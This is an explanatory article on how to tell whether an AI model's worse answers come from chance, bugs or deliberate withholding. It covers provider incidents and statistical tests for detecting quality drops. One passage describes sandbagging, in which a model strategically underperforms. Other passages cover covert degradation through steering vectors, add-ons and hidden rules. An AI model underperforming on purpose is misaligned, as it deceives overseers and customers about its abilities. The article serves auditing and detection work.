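# How to tell deliberate withholding from ordinary failure in AI models

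## Why a bad answer does not reveal its cause

Large language models sometimes give worse answers than they could. Often this is unintentional, because a model picks its words partly by chance and the software around it has bugs. If the cause is instead something like a rule, a cost setting or the model's own training, the shortfall is called withholding. The difference matters to customers, who pay for a certain quality, and to auditors and regulators, who rely on tests of what a model can do. But they usually see only the output, and any of these causes can produce the same bad output.

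Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that merges overlapping calendar bookings. Last week the same request produced code that passed every test, but today's code fails whenever one meeting ends just as the next begins. At least five different causes could explain the failure.

### Who decided what

The programmer may have got a bad answer by chance. This kind of failure, called a random error, comes from chance in sampling, the step in which the system picks the next piece of text, and it averages out over repeated tries. The provider, the company that runs the model for its users, decided to let chance play some part in the answers, but nobody decided that this answer should be bad.

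A fault, or bug, is an unintended defect in software, hardware or configuration that systematically worsens output. Someone usually chose to make the change that introduced it, without intending to make answers worse. In spring 2026, for instance, a bug in the coding tool Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

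In a product trade-off, the provider knowingly chooses a setting that lowers quality somewhat for the sake of speed or money. Anthropic did this in March 2026, when it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before answering. A provider may or may not announce a trade-off.

A hidden rule reflects a decision to give certain requests or users weaker answers and a decision to keep them from finding out. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with such a rule for requests about frontier AI development and, after protests, promised to make the restriction visible. Software that sorts requests by subject makes mistakes, so a request for a calendar function could trigger such a rule even though it has nothing to do with frontier AI development.

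The last candidate is sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a task it is able to do. It is harder to say who decided in this case. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes mechanisms that an operator installs on purpose from those that emerge under training pressure. If an operator installed the mechanism, the operator chose the underperformance. If it emerged, the developer chose the training but not this result, and "decided" fits the model only loosely. Researchers have mostly looked for sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities, so it is an unlikely explanation for a faulty calendar function.

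Trade-offs, hidden rules and sandbagging are all forms of withholding, so there are three basic causes to tell apart: random error, fault and withholding. Withholding is a neutral term here. It includes openly offering a cheaper, quicker setting, which most customers would not object to. The line between withholding and fault is sometimes unclear, since a provider may choose a setting for good reasons but badly underestimate how much it will worsen the answers, and so intend only part of the loss.

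Inability differs from all of these because a model that cannot solve a problem has nothing to withhold. Last week's working code is only weak evidence against inability, because it was a single success and the model may have produced it by luck.

### How a language model samples its text

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the steps in *The Token Not Taken*. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software called the decoder picks one token, usually with a pseudo-random number, and appends it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text as input.

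Temperature is a setting that controls how much room chance gets. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

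| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, sampling picks something other than the highest-scoring option more than a third of the time. Even "deny request", which scores far below the rest, comes up in about one draw in fifty.

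Sampling one unlikely token can greatly affect the output, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for everything after it. In the calendar function, using "<" instead of the correct "<=" would be enough to make the code fail for back-to-back meetings.

Chance can decide whether a model's code works. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. An official judge marked every program as accepted or not. Averaged over the models, 79.7% of problems had the same result on all five runs. On the remaining fifth, the same model given the same prompt passed on some runs and failed on others. Most runs used a temperature of 0.3, which is fairly low, and Zhou and colleagues note that the share of consistent results depends on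 temperature and on how many problems are of middling difficulty for the model. If the programmer's request belongs to that fifth, chance is enough to explain why it succeeded last week and failed today.

### Why the text varies at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should remove chance, but on most commercial services the same request still doesn't always produce the same text. The formula would require dividing by zero at T = 0, so software normally treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

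Part of the reason is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. With three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of operations therefore affects the result. If an ordinary computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

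Rounding alone would not make results vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the changes in order mainly to other customers' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its chips split up long sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts differ from that point on. He rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip gives results that match to the last bit.

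He also measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and letting it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

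The fix takes extra computing time. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, neither heavily optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work. It describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Unless a provider uses a mode like this, two different answers at temperature zero are no evidence that the model has changed.

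Different text need not be worse text. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that the model Opus 4.6, at temperature zero, wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code in each experiment, and every version was correct. Variable names and comments changed, but not what the program did. Scores can move a little as well. For *MemCode* (2026), researchers repeated a 1,540-question test six times at temperature zero, and the best and worst runs lay 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points, apart. (That pipeline had other sources of variation too, among them an automatic judge.)

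Rounding has more chances to change the answer in reasoning models, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a small difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy deviations of up to 9% from that work, in cases where the model was nominally unchanged. A customer who saw a gap that large from one day to the next could easily suspect that the provider had switched to a cheaper model.

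Raising the temperature does not remove rounding error. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is close to undecided, but hardly changes those near 0 or 1. For the customer, who cannot see or control the other requests on the server, these shifts are one more source of random error.

### What repeated tries can show

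Chance averages out over many tries, so the programmer can run the request repeatedly and count the successes. Suppose long experience shows that the assistant gets this request right half the time. The programmer then tests the claim that the success rate is still one half, which statisticians call the null hypothesis.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. One failure in one try has a p-value of 0.5, so a single bad answer is almost no evidence. Five failures in a row have a p-value of 1/32, about 3%. In 20 tries, 15 or more failures happen by chance about 2.1% of the time. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. Kübler and colleagues follow this convention but remark that the figure has no deeper meaning.

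A p-value of 2% means that an unchanged model would produce a result at least this extreme 2% of the time by luck, not that there is a 2% chance that the model is unchanged. If the programmer chooses 15 failures as the limit in advance, 2% is also the test's false-alarm rate. Even a low rate produces many false alarms when many people run the test. If 1,000 customers each try an unchanged model 20 times, about 21 of them will see 15 or more failures, and those customers are the most likely to complain in public.

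A test can also miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. If the assistant's success rate has dropped from 50% to 30%, the 20-try test detects the drop only 42% of the time, so a customer who finds nothing has learned very little. With 100 tries and an alarm at 59 or more failures, the false-alarm rate is 4.4% and the power to detect the same drop is about 99%. But the longer test detects a drop from 50% to 45% only about one time in four. It takes many tries to find small losses of quality, the kind a provider might accept to save money.

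Kübler and colleagues point out that when a modified model is compared with the original, both answer the same questions, so their scores are not independent. The simple formula for testing whether two separate coins have the same chance of heads therefore gives the wrong margin of error for this comparison.

### Real, triggered, meant

An investigation of a suspected drop in performance has to establish whether the drop is real, what triggers it, and whether it was deliberate. Each question builds on the one before.

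Suppose 70 of the 100 tries fail, far more than luck would explain. The success rate has fallen from 50% to about 30%. Every session might now succeed 30% of the time, or 60% of sessions might work as before while the other 40% always fail. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to identify the trigger, meaning the feature of a request, user or setting that causes the drop. The Claude Code bug was of the second kind, affecting only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and Anthropic says its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting.

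Finding what triggers a bad answer doesn't show whether anyone intended it. An hour of idleness was a clear trigger, but it set off a bug. The Fable 5 rule also had a clear trigger, the subject of the request, and Anthropic had put it there on purpose. An outside tester who varied one feature at a time could have found the same pattern in both cases: worse output with the feature present, normal output without it. Ferrara defines a concealed switch only by such patterns of input and output, not by intent, so the definition covers both switches that somebody built and switches that merely emerged. A paragraph in the 319-page safety document that Anthropic published with the model revealed that the Fable 5 rule was deliberate.

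## How providers have degraded output, by design and by accident

A provider can weaken a model's answers at several points between the customer's request and the response. Anthropic named three methods in its system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety document it released with the model: changing the prompt, applying steering vectors, and attaching small fine-tuned add-ons. A provider can also send the request to a weaker model, limit how much the model reasons, or compress its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Bugs at the same points can weaken answers by accident.

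### What each method changes

Changing the prompt is the simplest method. Chat and coding products normally put a block of instructions, the system prompt, before the customer's message. The provider can add a line there or reword the request itself without changing the model's weights. An instruction to be brief makes answers shorter, so customers may notice the effect even if they never see the instruction. Sometimes they can see the instruction too. In spring 2026 a Reddit user found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

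A steering vector acts inside the model. While processing a text, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. If h is the list at some layer, the software replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. Researchers often find v by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, say requests for careful code and requests for sloppy code, and subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other. The software can apply the vector to one request and leave the next one alone. Since the prompt and the weights stay the same, the customer has only the output to go on. A strong vector tends to make text repetitive or incoherent, which is easy to spot, but the effect of a weak one can look like ordinary mediocre work.

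The add-ons come from parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones frozen. In the best-known version, LoRA, the software adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the add-on holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep several add-ons in memory and choose one for each request. A provider can train an add-on to produce almost any behaviour, including writing code that runs but is poorly designed, so this method has no typical symptom. To detect it, an outsider would have to compare many outputs with those of the unmodified model.

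Routing sends the request to another model. It is called silent substitution if the provider does not tell the customer. A weaker substitute may differ in speed, style and knowledge of recent events, and if it splits text into tokens differently, the same request will produce a different token count on the bill. Some products route only part of a job. Claude Code sends some subtasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and Reddit users complained that it did so more often than they expected. According to InfoQ, customers could see this only in the tool's detailed logs.

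Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate work a model writes before it answers. Less effort means fewer tokens, quicker answers and lower costs, and customers can measure all of these if the provider shows the reasoning or at least counts it. Otherwise, they have to infer its length from delays and bills.

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it needs fewer chips and usually runs faster. Because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, the software has to round every weight to one of them, which slightly shifts the probability of nearly every token. In a single answer, the result looks much like the rounding noise that makes text vary at temperature zero. But the errors in the weights are the same on every run, so any loss of quality remains after averaging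 over many tries. No provider mentions compression in its account of any of the four incidents below.

### Three infrastructure faults, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some customers complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2025, describes three separate bugs.

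The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, according to study notes on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic balanced load across its servers misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ (2025) reported.

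According to a condensed copy of *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some customers therefore got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing. On Google's cloud service Vertex AI, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

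The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. It interfered with the step that selects the most probable tokens and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

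*The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on later complaints, puts the share of Claude Code users affected by these faults at roughly 30%. That is far above the 16% figure for requests because a user who sends many requests counts as affected if even one goes wrong. According to the commentary, Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the share of tasks it completes hardly changes, while people in long sessions notice all the small errors along the way.

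Anthropic denied deliberately reducing quality. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes its statement that it would "never reduce model quality" because of high demand, the time of day or server load. The details fit a fault well. Stray Thai characters save no money, and deliberate cost-cutting would be unlikely to affect different models on different platforms at different rates. But the three bugs explain only these complaints, so customers still had to trust Anthropic's broader claim that it would never reduce quality for those reasons.

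### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. It again found three causes, but one was a setting it had lowered on purpose.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic changed the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the high setting Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits on most tasks. Customers could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic says it explained the change in a dialog inside the product, but some customers evidently missed it. One commenter on the forum Hacker News learned of the change only after the quality of the output "nosedived". Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

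The second cause was the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy of each recent conversation so that the next message takes less computation. After an hour of inactivity that copy is gone, and the system has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to reduce this work by removing old reasoning once, when the customer returned. Instead, the software removed it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the customer sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

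A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic's aim had been to save money and that speed was an excuse. In its own account, Anthropic mentions both speed and the cost of resuming a session, but presents the cost as the customer's. The bug saved neither of them money, because each deletion changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

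The third cause was a change to the system prompt on 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The new instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

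A single customer would hardly notice a drop that small. If it means the model solves 47% of tasks instead of 50%, the customer would need about 1,700 tries to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Anthropic did not publish what share of traffic any of the three changes affected. It said that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. For customers with up-to-date software, none of the three was active from 10 to 16 April.

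Anthropic also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This is consistent with the effort cut if "models" means only the weights, which did not change. But customers pay for the answers, and Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium effort would make those slightly worse. By the definition used here, the cut was withholding, though it was mild and customers could reverse it. Fortune (2026) reported that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response.

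### The audit of 6,852 sessions

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, posted a statistical audit of Claude Code on GitHub in early April, before Anthropic published its explanation. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she said every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. The audit was possible only because Claude Code stores a transcript of each session on the customer's own computer.

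The logs belonged to an engineer who also posted the text, benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. They cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) between 30 January and 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, analysed them and wrote the report. Its main findings concern how the model worked:

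| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much the model was reasoning. In early March, Claude Code began hiding the reasoning in transcripts, but every reasoning block still carried a signature, a string of characters that gets longer as the reasoning does. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 across the 7,146 blocks where both were available. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning in a block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and about 600 after 12 March.

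These figures are good evidence that something changed in this engineer's sessions, but much weaker evidence about the cause, partly because the work changed too. The engineer ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The early period also contains only about 1,160 edits, working back from the percentages, against nearly 15,000 for 8 to 23 March. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, before any of the changes in dispute. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the earliest sessions probably ran on an older model.

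The engineer had written a "stop hook", a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" and force the model to continue. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This figure is widely repeated but deserves little weight. The engineer built the list of phrases in response to the failures it was meant to count, so one would expect a rise from zero. The analysis also contains slips. It ranks 5 p.m. as the worst hour of the day for reasoning, at 423 characters, and 7 p.m. as the second worst, at 373, although 373 is lower.

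Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, but that two other changes could have shortened the reasoning itself. One was the move to medium effort. The other was "adaptive thinking", introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. The audit's author replied that the sessions had used maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If so, neither change explains the decline.

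Another customer then sent in transcripts, and Cherny found that adaptive thinking was a problem there. The customer's software had requested high effort every time. Cherny wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. The customer tried it and reported similarly poor results.

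Anthropic's later postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes. InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with those causes, but the dates do not match well. The logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the prompt change and only six days after the caching bug began. Only the effort cut overlaps with much of the period the logs cover, and most of the decline in reading came before that cut.

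### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of restriction. If a request appeared to concern dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train another model on Claude's outputs, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the customer saw a notice. If a request was for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without telling the customer.

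Anthropic wrote in the system card that it made the rule because it feared "accelerating other AI developers" who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards (passage reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). It listed prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) as possible methods, but didn't say which it used for which request. It estimated that the rule would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (excerpted in Willison, 2026).

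Those two percentages mean that the rule would have affected very few customers but could have affected those few often. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the rule would have weakened the answers to about three in ten of their requests. AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower the proportion. A tester who picked 1,000 requests at random from all traffic would have had only a 26% chance of including even one affected request, and even then would have seen only a mediocre answer.

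People learned of the rule from the system card, not from any test, and within hours of the release AI researchers and developers were protesting on social media. The next day Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the restriction visible and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It had used almost the same words two months earlier about Claude Code's default effort. In that case it had accepted a small loss of quality in exchange for speed, whereas reducing quality was the aim of the Fable 5 restriction.

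Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. According to its list of changes, the new version describes a safeguard that passes these requests to an Opus model, as the other restrictions do. Anthropic also warned that customers might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that set off a restriction, while it adjusted the detection software.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

There is much less evidence for the fourth case. In July 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had lowered a reasoning setting for its model GPT-5.6 Sol during an experiment. OpenAI announced a change to the model that month, but its announcement does not mention reasoning.

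On 12 July OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the company was making GPT-5.6 Sol "more efficient across the board", so that customers of Codex and ChatGPT Work would use up less of their allowance (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said these products had reached 6 million active users, and promised that OpenAI would measure the exact effect of the change and share it. He did not say what proportion of traffic the change applied to or whether it affected quality.

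The announcement is compatible with either less reasoning or faster software that leaves every answer unchanged, since both would make a model cheaper to run. A customer who saw token counts fall that week could not have told from that alone whether OpenAI had removed waste or useful work. The report of a lowered setting therefore remains unconfirmed, and the table below lists it separately from the change OpenAI announced.

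### The four cases compared

The Claude Code incident takes up three rows because its causes differ on almost every point.

| Case | Was the change chosen? | Was the harm intended? | Was it disclosed? | Could users have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude infrastructure, Aug–Sept 2025 | No, three bugs | No | Afterwards, on 17 September | Stray foreign characters, yes; wrong routing, only as worse answers |
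| Claude Code, default effort, 4 March–7 April 2026 | Yes | A small loss, accepted for speed | Yes, in a dialog | Yes, in the effort setting |
| Claude Code, caching bug, 26 March–10 April 2026 | One deletion, yes; repeated deletion, no | No | Afterwards, in April | The forgetfulness, yes; the cause, no |
| Claude Code, length limits, 16–20 April 2026 | Yes | No, earlier tests showed no loss | Afterwards, in April | Shorter answers, yes; the 3% drop, hardly |
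| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, for the targeted requests | In the system card, but not during use | Not from an ordinary answer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Efficiency change, yes; lower reasoning setting, unconfirmed | Unknown | Efficiency change, yes; no mention of a reasoning setting | Lower usage, yes; its cause, no |

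## Testing whether a drop in quality is more than chance

Anthropic could trace the 3% drop in Claude Code because it controls the system prompt. Customers don't control it, but they can run a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers) and repeat it when they suspect the service has got worse. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right in March and 78% in April. To tell whether that drop is more than chance, the tester also needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed, which depends on how many individual answers switched between right and wrong.

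### The standard error of a score

Give each answer a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the probability of a right answer. The variance of one mark, its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent marks add up, so the total of n marks has variance np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

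SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points. A score lands within 1.96 standard errors of its true value about 95% of the time, so the margin here is roughly 2.5 points either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score. Its derivation treats the questions as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions, so the standard error covers chance in both which questions ended up in the benchmark and which answers the model happened to give.

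The variance of the gap between two unrelated scores is the sum of their variances. The standard error of the gap between 80% and 78% is therefore √(1.26² + 1.31²), or 1.82 points. The gap divided by its standard error, called z, is 2 / 1.82, or about 1.1. Chance alone produces a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 27% of the time, so this calculation gives no reason to think anything has changed.

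But the two scores are related, because the model answered the same questions in both months. If the results were independent, they would differ on about 332 of the 1,000 questions. In practice far fewer results change, because a question that was hard in March is usually still hard in April.

### Counting only the answers that changed

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two percentages that come from the same people or, here, the same questions. It needs the results question by question, for example:

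| | Right in April | Wrong in April |
|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 770 | 30 |
| Wrong in March | 10 | 190 |

The 960 questions with the same result both times give no hint of which month was better, so the test ignores them. If the service has not changed, luck is equally likely to move an answer either way, and each of the 40 changed answers amounts to a coin toss. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. In b + c fair tosses, the difference b − c averages zero and has a variance of b + c. Dividing the difference by its standard error and squaring gives McNemar's statistic:

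(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10, and the p-value is about 0.002. The 2-point drop, which had looked like noise, is therefore strong evidence of a change.

Now suppose that 110 answers went from right to wrong and 90 went from wrong to right. The scores are again 80% and 78%, but the statistic is 20² / 200 = 2, and the p-value is about 0.16. When 200 answers change, a surplus of 20 in one direction is common by chance. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two scores alone; they also need the number of answers that changed in each direction.

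Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version because they only want to know whether a model has got worse. They compute the exact probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses. In the two examples, the probabilities are about 0.001 and 0.09.

### One verdict from several benchmarks

Applying McNemar's test to several benchmarks gives a p-value for each but no overall verdict. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results. The pooled test adds up the changed answers from all the benchmarks as if they were one large set, and works best when a change does a little damage everywhere. The max-drop test uses the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its own noise, and simulates coin tosses for all the benchmarks to estimate how often the largest such drop would be at least that big by chance. It works well when the damage is confined to one subject, such as mathematics.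 Fisher's method takes the p-value p_i from each of T benchmarks and computes −2 Σ ln p_i, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. In simulations, it was a good compromise between the other two.

They tried the tests on several open models, including two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller one answered 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, the larger one 20,282 from five. They compared each model with modified versions of itself, all at temperature zero. These are some of the results:

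| Version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in score (points) | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, identical rerun | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

(The cache holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far.)

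The number of changed answers is a poor measure of damage, because even the identical rerun changed 331 answers, nearly all of them in mathematics. The second and third rows of the table have almost the same number of changes, but in the second row they cancelled out, while in the third about 200 more answers got worse than got better. A fixed threshold that ignores drops below 2 points, which Kübler and colleagues took from earlier research, would have missed every loss in the table.

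Their most striking claim is that the tests can distinguish a 0.3% drop from noise. It rests on the last row, where the three combined p-values are 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They count a model as degraded if any of the three is below 0.05. That rule guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. They also made 17 comparisons. If every modification had been harmless, an average of about 0.4 comparisons would have had a pooled p-value of 0.025 or less by chance. So the evidence for this drop is moderate, and much weaker than the evidence for the 0.79-point drop. By their formula, a test of this size has about a two-in-three chance of detecting a 0.3-point drop.

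The any-of-three rule also flags a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, whose overall score fell by only 0.11 points. Most of the signal comes from one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where 17 answers got worse and 4 got better. The pooled test gives p = 0.21 and the max-drop test gives p = 0.014. This may well be a false alarm, because a version that also rounded the activations to 8 bits showed no such loss on that benchmark, where 27 answers got worse and 24 got better.

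### Detecting smaller drops with fewer questions

Most customers can't afford 25,000 questions per check. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, comparing results question by question on about 1,000 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. If a benchmark is smaller, the tester can ask each question several times and average the scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

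Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why it helps to both compare models on the same questions and average over several answers to each question. Using the same questions removes most of the noise from differences in difficulty, and averaging reduces the noise from sampling the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant if the tester uses neither technique. Using either one lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

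A tester can also drop questions whose results never change between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times on 12,032 questions at a temperature of 0.3, and 5,604 of the questions had the same result every time. Leaving those out nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the answers that changed under 4-bit compression. This works because compression errors mostly affect questions the model was already unsure about. But a hidden rule could make a model fail questions it otherwise always gets right, and a trimmed benchmark might no longer contain them.

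Agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, vary more from run to run than models that answer single questions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of coding agents in each configuration on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. A customer who happened to get the best run in March and the worst in April would think the agent had lost about a fifth of its ability.

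### Related questions counted as independent

The formula for the standard error assumes that each question adds new information. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller shows how to correct the standard error for correlations within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

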